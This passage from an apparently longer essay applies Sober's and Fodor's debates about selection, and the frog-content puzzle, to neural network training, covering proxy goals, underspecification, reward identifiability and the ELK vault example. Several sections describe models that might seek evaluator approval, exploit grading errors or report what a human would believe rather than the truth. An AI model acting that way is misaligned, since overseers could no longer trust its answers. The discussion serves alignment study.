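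Going to the coin and going right are alternatives of this kind, but a heart's pumping and thumping are not. Fodor's mistake was to treat every pair of traits that always occur together like the two motives. There is no selection for one motive over the other, but the reason has nothing to do with whether nature has a mind or biology has laws.

### Skinner's pigeons and Harnad's answer

The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained learning by *reinforcement*. An animal produces new behaviour spontaneously, and behaviour that brings a reward becomes more frequent in similar circumstances. This also fairly describes the update rule that trains the corridor agent. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini write that Skinner's account of learning and Darwin's account of evolution are "identical in all but name". They hope to refute Darwin much as the linguist Noam Chomsky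 is supposed to have refuted Skinner. Fodor had drawn the parallel in his earlier paper, where he notes that mental states with different contents can cause the same behaviour, so one can't tell them apart by their consequences for reinforcement.

Harnad (2009) illustrates the point in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, a response to Fodor's Montreal lectures, with a trainer who rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle. The animal might be choosing whatever is green, whatever is triangular, or only things that are both, and its record of rewards doesn't show which. According to Harnad, Fodor infers that Skinner was wrong to think reinforcement shapes behaviour, and that Darwin was likewise wrong to think natural selection shapes organisms.

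Harnad's answer is to do more experiments. We can offer the animal a green circle or a red triangle and see what it does. In evolution, if a fox is swift and has a smooth tail, we can vary the two traits separately and see which one helps it survive. Harnad considers separating correlated variables ordinary science and does not see the need for it as an objection to either theory.

He is right that the questions have answers, but the two experiments answer different questions. The fox experiment shows which trait caused success, while offering a pigeon a green circle shows which feature the trained pigeon now responds to, not which feature earned it grain. Suppose the only alternative to the green triangle in training was a red circle. A pigeon that pecked at green things would have earned exactly as much grain as one that pecked at triangles. The trainer might have connected the feeder to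 a sensor that detects shape, and the later test might still show that the pigeon responds to colour. Both findings could be correct, and neither would explain why the pigeon came to respond to colour.

Skinner's theory has other problems, but they don't carry over to trained networks. Harnad objects that reinforcement can't account for most complex behaviour, and he endorses Chomsky's argument that children get too little evidence to learn the deepest rules of grammar by trial and error. Godfrey-Smith adds that people also learn by watching others and by reasoning, and that Skinner could be wrong and Darwin right even though their theories have a similar structure. These objections dispute whether reinforcement explains what people do. We know that reinforcement produced the corridor agent's behaviour, because the designers ran the updates. Fodor's remark about states with the same consequences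 does apply directly to the agent.

### Whether the designers' intention counts

Training, unlike evolution, has designers who want something in particular. *What Darwin Got Wrong* treats breeding as the easy case, because we can ask breeders what they were selecting for. Animals bred for better wool or more milk often ended up with curly tails and floppy ears as well, but the breeders would tell us that they weren't selecting for the ears. Likewise, the designers of the corridor would tell us that they were selecting for an agent that goes to the coin.

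In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection among AI systems will favour selfish ones. They hold that AI development is more like domestication, because people with foresight do the selecting and can favour traits such as docility and obedience. In their view, the more a process depends on intelligent direction, the less it resembles standard Darwinian evolution.

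We can learn a breeder's purpose by asking her, but her answer doesn't settle which trait affected her choices. Darwin thought an important part of breeding was what he called unconscious selection, in which people try to own and breed from the best animals without aiming at a new breed. Harnad, who discusses the passage, adds that a breeder might truthfully say he selected for curly tails while also favouring larger ones without realising it. He suggests that we could test breeders too, by uncoupling the two traits and seeing whether they still choose as strongly. The breeder's intention is then only one piece of evidence about how she would choose.

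A sincere intention also need not change what Granny breeds. Suppose her neighbour grows the same zinnias but wants elaborate roots, and digs up each plant to check. As long as the plants with the best roots also fetch the best prices, they both keep the same plants and have the same flowers the following year. Their aims begin to matter when a plant has splendid flowers but poor roots, because Granny keeps it and the neighbour throws it away.

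A breeder has an advantage over a reward program because she can notice differences she hadn't thought of beforehand. Suppose she wants dogs that are gentle with children, and plans to keep every dog that stays calm during a short visit from a quiet child. One dog stays calm because it is watching the child and moving carefully, and another because it is half asleep. A program that checks only for growling would pass both, but the breeder can see the difference and keep only the first. If she is still unsure, she can test the dogs again with a noisier child.

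The dogs behaved differently during the visit, so a more detailed rule could have separated them as well. In the corridor, no rule could do this. Write $\tau$ for the complete record of an episode, $r(\tau)$ for the reward it receives, and $P_D(\tau)$ for the probability that an agent with disposition $D$ produces that record in training. The agent's average reward is

$$J(D) = \sum_\tau P_D(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

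Going to the coin and going right lead to the same moves in training, so $P_D(\tau) = P_{D'}(\tau)$ for every record, and $J(D) = J(D')$ whatever the reward function $r$ is. Even if the designers replaced their one-line check with a much more detailed definition of seeking a coin, an agent that simply goes right would still get full reward. A breeder who could only watch the training episodes would do no better. The dog breeder has an advantage because she can look at something else or arrange a new trial, and her intention matters because it leads her to do so.

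Designers can also act as breeders. They could train twenty corridor networks from different starting parameters, put the coin in cell 2, and keep only the networks that go left. Training and culling together would then favour going to the coin over going right, although none of the twenty training runs did. The comparison with domestication therefore fits a system's whole development better than a single training run. Over months of development, people discard models and change the data according to what they want, which they don't do during a run with a fixed reward and fixed data.

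A person who grades each answer during training falls somewhere in between. She can penalise a kind of evasion that nobody anticipated when the run began, if it shows in the answers she reads. If the developers replace her with a fixed reward model trained on her past ratings, anything new she would have noticed later can no longer affect the run.

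## When the proxy lies on the same causal path as the intended outcome

In Sober's toy, a ball's colour has no effect on where the ball ends up, so it is easy to say what the toy selects for. Sometimes, though, two properties that go together are both causes of the outcome, because one leads to the other. When a model is trained on human judgments, for example, doing a task well leads an evaluator to approve of the work, and that approval leads to a high score. Good work and approval both contribute to the score, so an experiment like the one with the pink ball won't rule out either.

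### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of case using frogs. The leopard frog has poor eyesight and, as Artiga explains, can't tell a fly from a bee or a pellet. It throws out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies to feed the frogs. (Frogs eat other animals too, but philosophers usually ignore this to keep the example simple.) We can ask whether frogs were selected for detecting flies, small dark moving things, or food.

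The question comes from a debate about how a brain state can be *about* something. *Teleological theories* hold that this depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use the state, where a system's function is usually taken to be what it was selected for doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories need a notion of function that allows for failure, because a brain state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. For example, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its visual state means "fly", but has seen correctly and was just unlucky if the state means "small, dark, moving thing".

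Fodor argued that selection can't settle which of these properties the frog's state represents. Sober's reply about hearts doesn't work here, because more than one of the properties contributes to the frog's success. Suppose we give frogs pellets that look like flies. They snap and go hungry. If we instead paint real flies to match the leaves, the frogs don't snap, and again go hungry. In Sober's toy, a small ball still drops to the bottom if it is pink, so color doesn't affect the sorting, but the frog fails if we remove either property. Artiga concludes that Sober's test can't choose between the properties, because it separates causes from non-causes and all of them are causes.

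The problem would remain even if small dark moving things were often not flies. In one of Karen Neander's examples, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope's blood then takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, and it becomes better fed and more resistant to disease. Each of these steps helped the gene spread, so there was selection for all of them, and it isn't obvious which one is *the* function of the haemoglobin.

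Many philosophers have tried to single out one link in the causal chain by asking what frogs would have evolved to detect if the links had not occurred together. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles, so the frog's state must be about flies. But the same reasoning supports other answers. According to Artiga, Kim Sterelny used it to conclude that the frog represents flies. Ruth Millikan used it to conclude that the frog represents food, since frogs would not have evolved to catch flies that didn't nourish them. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, extend the reasoning to fitness. Frogs would not have evolved to catch food that did nothing for their survival or reproduction, so the frog must represent a "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that this would presumably be true of every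 representation in every animal, which is absurd.

### Which link is the function?

Goode and Griffiths think it is a mistake to treat these descriptions as rivals, because they belong to different levels of explanation, as being red and being coloured do. They think each description is useful in a different science. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects moving black dots, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects whatever enhances its fitness. They call this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

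Artiga objects that if what a frog represents depends on what a scientist wants to explain, then nobody has shown how representation arises in nature. He also rejects the comparison with colours, because a thing can be small, dark and moving without being food, and food can be large and still. This seems to refute the comparison, but not the idea that several answers could be true at once.

Neander argues that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because a system can only have been selected for dispositions it had, and the frog's visual system doesn't react to how nutritious a thing is. It does react to the light coming off a fly as well as to the fly, so Neander adds a second condition. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round, so its state represents the fly's visible features and not the light.

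On this account, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake, so the account may seem to allow too few errors. It does allow some, since a frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark. The account is harder to extend beyond perception. People can think about tomorrow, for example, although tomorrow can't have caused the thought.

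Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the visual state, the frog's system for catching prey. That system helped ancestral frogs survive only when the tongue landed on food, so she concludes that the state means "frog food". One difficulty is that many other things also had to be true on those occasions. For example, the fly wasn't carrying a deadly infection, and no crow was waiting to eat the frog. It would be odd to include all this in what the frog sees.

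Paul Pietroski raised another difficulty using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or some flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's visual state means something like "fewer snorf this way". But if we planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk up to it. Whatever we decide the state means, this test would show that the kimu respond to red, much as moving the coin would reveal the response in the corridor case.

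Fred Dretske's theory starts from what a state reliably indicates, and he illustrated its main problem with ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the mud, where there is little of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet can lead them up to their death. The bacteria's magnets indicate low oxygen only *by* indicating magnetic north, so if there was selection for one, there was selection for the other. Their reading for north was correct, which makes it hard to say, as we would like to, that they gave a false reading.

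Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If its list of signs can keep growing, its state can't simply be about the signs on the list. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops when the creature dies, so the list is always complete in the end. The requirement also seems to rule out representation by innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition. Loewer's point also applies to training, which always stops after a finite number of cases.

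David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect it was selected to produce, and that a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desire it works with. If a desire for food sends you to the fridge, the belief you are acting on is that there is food there. Papineau thinks that what a creature represents is indeterminate if it doesn't have separate beliefs and desires, and that this is harmless. But frogs have some states that inform them and others that motivate them, so it isn't clear whether they count as such creatures. The problem also arises for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may want sex and not babies, even if babies were what mattered to their ancestors' fitness.

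*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a later paper on the frog, describes a consensus that none of the existing solutions is convincing. But the philosophers agree that frogs react to small dark moving things, that enough of these were flies, and that the flies fed them. They would all expect a frog to snap at a pellet, but they disagree about whether it would be making a mistake. We can judge a claim about training without settling that question, by asking what affected the score and what the trained system responds to.

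### From good work to a recorded score

Suppose a model answers drivers' yes-or-no questions about whether roads are open. An evaluator looks up each road and enters 1 if she thinks the answer is correct and 0 if she doesn't. A training program then uses the number to change the model's parameters. When all goes well, the answer is correct, the evaluator judges it correct, the record shows a 1, and the program changes the parameters accordingly.

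The update rule from the corridor multiplies each parameter change by the score and has no term for the state of the road or the evaluator's opinion. Suppose the model answers that a bridge is open, and the evaluator relies on yesterday's notice and enters a 1. The parameters change the same way whether or not the bridge closed overnight. If she approves of the answer but types 0 by mistake, the rule makes no change. Given the model's answer and the score, the earlier links in the causal chain make no further difference to the update, and statisticians say that the answer and the score *screen off* those links.

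The earlier links still affect which score the model gets. Let $p$ be the proportion of the model's answers that are true, and suppose that the evaluator's belief about a road is right 95% of the time, whichever answer the model gives. If she never mistypes, the average score is

$$0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.90\,p$$

A true answer therefore earns 0.90 more than a false one on average, so training selects for true answers. But true answers earn more only because the evaluator approves of them more often. Any answer she approves of earns 1, even if it is false. A model that always told the truth would average 0.95, while a model that always gave the answer she believed would average 1.00. If her beliefs were right in every training case, both models would average 1.00.

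By Sober's definition, training selected for both true answers and approved answers, since truth and approval each cause an episode to earn more reward. Training also selected for a high score, but this is true of every training run that uses a score. Pointing it out is informative only if the model could get the score without the approval, for example by editing the record.

A true answer, the evaluator's judgment and the number in the record are separate events, and each can occur without the others, whereas the two descriptions of the corridor agent's last move refer to a single event. Goode and Griffiths seem right that several claims about selection can be true together, but here the reason is that there are several causes. What such a claim implies depends on what the trait was selected *over*. Training selected for true answers over false ones that the evaluator would catch, but not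 over false ones that she would miss, and a developer who relies on the model will usually care about those.

The frog reacts to a dark shape, and the food that matters to its survival comes later on the causal path. Selection would tend to favour a frog that could tell flies from pellets, if one appeared, because it would waste fewer snaps. In training, by contrast, what the designers want comes first and the score comes last. A model that could tell true answers from answers that only seem true to the evaluator, and gave only the true ones, would never score higher for it, and would score lower whenever the evaluator was wrong.

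The model won't necessarily aim at approval or at the score. One commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects to the assumption that if a reward function grades some events wrongly, training will select a policy that exploits the errors. The commenter points out that rewards strengthen particular computations inside the network, so we would need to know which ones. This seems right, since a model might answer correctly by looking up the road, and the reward would then strengthen that computation even though the reward depended on the evaluator's opinion.

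Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting a model to seek reward also make a range of related motivations plausible. Those reasons are that reward is a simple goal and that a model pursuing it needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. In the roads example, a model might care about the evaluator's approval or about the number in the record, and either motivation would get the same reward as long as the evaluator never mistyped. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that causal diagrams of selection leave out how a model's own reflection might change what it wants, and that this could turn out to be the main influence on its motivations.

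### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this difference matters. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

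To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some sense account for the tampering. The researchers would therefore like to add a second output, the *reporter*, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label answers reliably only when they understand what happened, so the researchers train the reporter on cases where a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully in harder cases.

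At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it in human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports which of these places they fall in.
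- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake that would fool anyone watching, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. The code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues has the same structure, with an engineer's verdict in place of the observer's belief.

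It might seem that enough labels would eventually reveal the difference. Write $t(x)$ for the true answer in case $x$, supposing that the predictor has worked it out, and $h(x)$ for what the human judge would believe. The labels come from the judge, so the label for $x$ is $h(x)$. If the judge labels $n$ cases and gets $m$ of them wrong, the two reporters' error rates are

$$L_{\text{simulator}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h(x_i)] = 0, \qquad L_{\text{translator}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[t(x_i) \neq h(x_i)] = \frac{m}{n}$$

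where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the judge is right about all of the first 1,000 cases, both reporters have an error rate of zero. If she then labels another 100,000 cases correctly, both rates are still zero. If she misjudges 30 of those cases, the translator disagrees with 30 labels and the simulator with none. More labels from the same judge either leave the reporters equal or favour the simulator, and they never favour the translator. (This assumes that the simulator can predict her mistakes. If she simply presses the wrong key, the label counts against both.)

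We can't use the theories of function to predict which reporter training will produce. Neander could rule out food because the frog's eyes don't react to nutritional value. The reporter can react to either link, since the predictor's calculations contain both the position of the diamond and the video that people would see. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on who counts as the user of the reports. The reports help the diamond's owner only if they are true, but during training a report succeeded if it matched what the judge believed.

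A better judge can rule out some simulators. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering. A reporter that simulates this observer will therefore give the wrong answer, while the translator will give the right one. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses will also be right. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

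The judges could also use AI assistants to learn about the physics, but gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that has to explain them to people. Within a realistic budget, the predictor could still use facts that the best-informed judge didn't know, and a reporter that simulated this judge would miss them. The researchers even consider having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. But that model might have no part that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people couldn't use it to label the answers.

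Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case, rejecting a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. These arguments therefore don't show that the simulator is the likely result. They think it plausible that translating the predictor's knowledge is the most natural way to answer the questions, but say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

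Better labels aren't enough in the worst case, so researchers also look for ways to favour the translator over other reporters that fit the labels equally well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations would look the same to a person, while the translator may give different answers. However, a simulator could use the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the situations that a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary more without making them more truthful.

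## Checking whether the training signal separates the candidates

In simple cases we can calculate whether training favours one disposition over another. We list the candidates, find the training cases in which they would act differently, and work out how much their average loss or reward differs. The last step matters because different behaviour doesn't always earn different reward. An agent that moves one cell left before walking to cell 10 still earns 1, because the corridor's reward doesn't depend on the number of moves.

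### Candidates that agree in every training case

Let $f$ and $g$ be two candidates that give an output for each input $x$, and let $p(x, y)$ be the probability that training presents input $x$ with desired output $y$. The difference in their expected loss is

$$L(f) - L(g) = \sum_{(x,y)\,:\,f(x) \neq g(x)} p(x,y)\,\big[\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(g(x), y)\big]$$

For any loss that depends only on the outputs, inputs on which the candidates agree add nothing to the difference between their expected losses. If the candidates agree on every input that can appear in training, their expected losses are equal.

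In reinforcement learning, an agent's moves affect which situations it meets next. Suppose policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose each move with the same probability in every situation that $\pi$ reaches in training. They then meet the same situations equally often in training, so their expected rewards are equal, as with the policies of going right and going to the coin.

An agent also reaches some situations by *exploring*, which means making moves it doesn't currently favour. Suppose an agent goes right from cells 5 to 9 but left from cells 1 to 4. If it always makes its favoured move, it never enters cell 4 and gets a reward of 1 every time. If 5% of its moves in training go the wrong way at random, it sometimes enters cell 4, turns left and gets stuck by the wall, so its average reward falls to about 0.95. An agent that goes right from every cell recovers from its wrong moves and still gets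 almost exactly 1.

However, exploring doesn't separate going right from going to the coin. It changes where the agent is, but the coin stays in cell 10, to the right of every cell the agent can explore.

### The corridor with a few distinguishing cases

Suppose the designers now put the coin in cell 2 in a share $e$ of the training episodes and leave it in cell 10 in the rest. An agent that goes to the coin always earns 1, while an agent that goes right earns nothing when the coin is in cell 2:

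$$J(\text{go to the coin}) = 1, \qquad J(\text{go right}) = (1-e)\cdot 1 + e \cdot 0 = 1 - e$$

If $e = 0.02$, the averages are 1 and 0.98, and about 20 of 1,000 episodes (usually between 11 and 29) distinguish the two policies. Training now selects for going to the coin over going right.

The designers' placement of the coin matters. If they moved it to a random cell other than 5 and 10 in 2% of episodes, about half of those episodes would not separate the candidates, because an agent that goes right touches a coin in cells 6 to 9 on its way. That agent would average 0.99.

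The calculation also assumes that both agents carry out their rule perfectly. An agent that tries to go to the coin but fails in 3% of episodes averages 0.97, which is less than the 0.98 of an agent that goes right without mistakes. So partway through training, a network might do better by going right, even though a perfect coin-seeker would score higher.

Nobody can read every training example for a large language model, but a developer can take a sample. Suppose she wants to know whether her data separate giving correct answers from sounding confident. She could read 1,000 randomly chosen examples and look for any in which the correct answer would sound hesitant. If she finds none, such examples probably make up less than 0.3% of the data, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 0.05. But a dataset of a million examples could still contain almost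 3,000 of them, and the check covers only the candidates she has thought of.

### Why a small difference may not decide the result

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming it may return any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. They measure reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing case. If the share of distinguishing cases is no larger than $\varepsilon$, that policy is still within the tolerance. For example, with a tolerance of 0.03, training may return an agent that goes right in the corridor when $e = 0.02$.

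This proves only that training could return such a policy, but in experiments with simulated mice in mazes, it often did. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, mice trained on a fixed mixture of mazes still tended to head for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they hadn't tried smaller shares. No single percentage is safe for every task, and when the difference in expected reward is small, which policy training returns seems to depend a lot on the details of how the network learns.

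Distinguishing cases can fail to have an effect under the simple update rule from the corridor, because an episode with a reward of 0 changes nothing. Suppose a network has learned to go right 99% of the time even when the coin is on its left. If the coin is in cell 2, the network will move the three cells left to reach it in only about one episode in a million. Twenty episodes with the coin there would almost certainly leave its parameters unchanged. Many practical methods compare each reward with an average, so a failure can make the moves that led to it less likely. But in a network like this one, that effect is weak for a move that is already 99% likely.

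In an online discussion of how reinforcement learning shapes an agent's values, one participant gives a more extreme example. Suppose AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, could get a million points of reward through a glitch that requires a sequence of 300 precise actions. The policy that exploits the glitch has by far the highest expected reward. But if the program had a 50% chance of getting each action right, it would find the sequence about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. The participant compares people who overlook how unlikely the program is to find such a policy to a gunsmith who expects wolves to evolve sniper rifles because wolves with rifles would be very fit.

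Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe another way in which a worse solution can win, using a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that a complex solution has a loss per example that is lower by $d$ than that of a simple one, and that $k$ measures how much more complex it is. After $n$ examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the simple solution is still the more probable one as long as

$$n\,d < k \log n$$

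For example, if $d = 0.02$ and $k = 5$, the simple solution stays ahead until about 1,900 examples. If $d = 0$, it stays ahead for any number of examples.

The result applies to Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible parameter values, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the two can behave similarly. They cite an experiment in which small networks resembling language models first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that was more accurate but memorised its training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour either the intended trait or the proxy.

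### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies training procedures that could return many different models that do about equally well on *held-out* data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. It calls such procedures *underspecified*. The proxy usually works as well as the intended trait on held-out data, so passing a held-out test doesn't show that a model has learned the intended trait.

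D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which infected people infect others and the number of days $D$ they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second. They fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ they started from.

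They found the same problem in larger systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a run's random choices. On ordinary test images, the classifiers' accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

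Another of their experiments resembles genetic hitchhiking. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a program that predicts a medical trait can often use one variant in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice from the same groups of linked variants. The predictors were about equally accurate for British people, whose data they were trained on, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. The training data didn't determine which variants to use, and the choice mattered for people in whom the variants were linked differently.

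D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the proxy improves performance in training. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious patches of skin. Those marks reflect the doctors' judgment, so a classifier that ignored them could do worse on the training data. In that case we would expect every run to make the same mistake, whereas underspecification can show up as differences between runs.

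A developer can therefore learn something by training several models with different seeds and testing them on unusual cases. If the models behave differently there, the training signal probably didn't determine how to handle those cases. Matching behaviour is harder to interpret. Every seed might produce an agent that moves to the right because that rule is easier for the network to learn, even if the training signal didn't favour it over going to the coin.

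More recently, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have applied the point to AI alignment. They argue that networks with equally low loss may compute their answers differently, and that this explains why they behave differently in new situations. They conclude that developers need to understand a model's internal structure as well as its test results. They also argue that training might still settle on a simpler approximation even if only the intended behaviour fits the data best.

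### Penalties on parameter size

Developers often add a term to the loss that penalizes larger parameters, partly to stop a network from fitting accidental details of its data. This penalty can separate candidates even when they behave identically in training.

In the two-parameter corridor network, the agent goes right with probability $\sigma(b + w\,c)$, where $c$ is positive when the coin is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Suppose the coin is always on the right in training and the network has learned to go right more than 99% of the time, with $b + w\,c = 6$. Let the penalty be proportional to $b^2 + w^2$. An agent that simply goes right has $b = 6$ and $w = 0$, so $b^2 + w^2$ is 36. An agent that goes to the coin has $b = 0$, and the value of $w$ it needs depends on which numbers the designers use for the coin's direction:

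| Numbers used for right and left | $b^2 + w^2$ for going right | $b^2 + w^2$ for going to the coin | How often the agent with the smallest penalty goes left when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 2 and −2 | 36 | 9 | 97% |
| ½ and −½ | 36 | 144 | 3% |

All of these agents behave identically in training. The agent with the smallest penalty uses a mixture of $b$ and $w$. Its behavior when the coin is on its left depends on a choice of units that the designers may have made without thinking about it.

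If we count the penalty as part of the training signal, training with 2 and −2 favours going to the coin over going right because the coin-seeking agent has smaller parameters. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* small parameters but only selection *of* coin-seeking. If the designers switched to ½ and −½, the same penalty would favour going right.

Gradient descent can have a similar preference without any penalty. D'Amour and colleagues note that when training changes only a network's last layer, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest parameters among those that fit the data perfectly. Here the training signal is the same for every perfect fit, so the preference is an inductive bias, not selection.

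### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

An agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine what it is pursuing. A similar problem arises in *reward learning*, where a program tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour or from people's comparisons of different behaviours. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that many reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when there is an unlimited amount of it.

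Suppose we watch an expert repeatedly walk from cell 5 to a coin that is always in cell 10. It might be earning 1 for touching the coin or 1 for reaching cell 10. It might even be earning 1 for touching a coin in cell 10 and losing 1 for touching a coin anywhere else. We also learn little about the reward in cell 3, which the expert could visit but doesn't, except that it isn't worth the detour.

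Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if the same behaviour is best under every reward function that fits the data in the task at hand. In the training corridor, walking to cell 10 is best under all the reward functions above. If the coin moves to cell 2, the best behaviour depends on the reward function.

A smaller change can also make the candidate rewards disagree. Suppose that pressing a button opens either the left or the right door with equal probability, and that an expert's choices show only that pressing it is worth ½ on average. The reward might be 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, or the reverse. In a building where the button always opens the left door, pressing it would be worth either 1 or 0, and we couldn't determine which from the expert's choices.

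Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For many kinds of data, if actions have different effects in the new environment, the learned reward for those actions could be anything. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to, as they do with the doors. They suggest combining data from several environments, which can rule out reward functions that no amount of data from one environment could.

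### What gradient descent can tell apart

The online discussion that produced the AlphaStar example began with the claim that agents selected hard enough for doing well at something will end up caring about something like it. For instance, an agent selected for human approval might seek approval even where people would object if they knew all the facts.

The participant who brought up the wolves replied that training selects just as strongly for anything else that would have received the same feedback. One of his examples was seeking human approval until next year and then caring about unusual situations that involve making cheese. He accepted that one could reasonably object that this disposition is more complicated than simply seeking approval, but said that the objection is about how networks learn rather than what training selects for.

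He then asked whether gradient descent can distinguish agents by how far their pursuit of approval would extend beyond the training cases. Another participant answered that it can't, but added that trained systems often extend what they learned in sensible ways. Agents trained to score well in Atari games still do fairly well from new starting positions, and image classifiers work on new images. He thought an agent would plausibly keep maximizing the reward, or something closely correlated with it, after training.

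The claim that gradient descent can't distinguish the candidates requires that they behave identically in every training case and that nothing else in the loss, such as a penalty on parameter size, separates them. Even then, the two are tied only on the loss, and an inductive bias may still favour one.

The first requirement often fails in practice. The participant who doubted selection arguments gave the example of hiring a dogsitter. You can't see what a sitter will do alone in your house, but you can reject anyone who steals from you during the interview. If people who steal in front of you are also more likely to steal when you're out, rejecting them selects slightly against hidden theft, but it doesn't screen out a thief who behaves perfectly while you watch.

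The more optimistic claim requires either that new situations resemble the training cases in the ways that matter, or that the network has an inductive bias towards the intended trait. The Atari example mainly supports the first. A new starting position seldom separates the intended trait from a proxy, so we would expect an agent with either to score highly there. The optimistic participant noted that in CoinRun, going right and going to the coin coincide both in training and in tests drawn from similar levels. An agent that goes right would pass those tests and confirm his prediction that trained agents keep earning reward. He is right that trained agents often keep doing well in familiar surroundings, but they can do so even when the loss fails to distinguish the candidates.

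Another argument from the same discussion is that as developers train systems on a wider range of tasks, fewer proxies will match the reward in all of them. This seems right, but the tasks have to vary in ways that separate the proxy from the intended trait. The corridor's designers could make a million versions with different lengths, wall colours and starting cells for the agent, but if the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that goes right will earn full reward in every version.

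## Predicting which candidate is learned when the reward is equal

When two candidates earn the same reward in training, the network's behavior in situations where they would act differently depends on the learner and its history: how the designers encoded the inputs, the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting parameters and the order of the training cases. Some of these factors push every run in the same direction, so a developer could in principle predict their effect, while others vary with the random seed.

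### Sources of inductive bias

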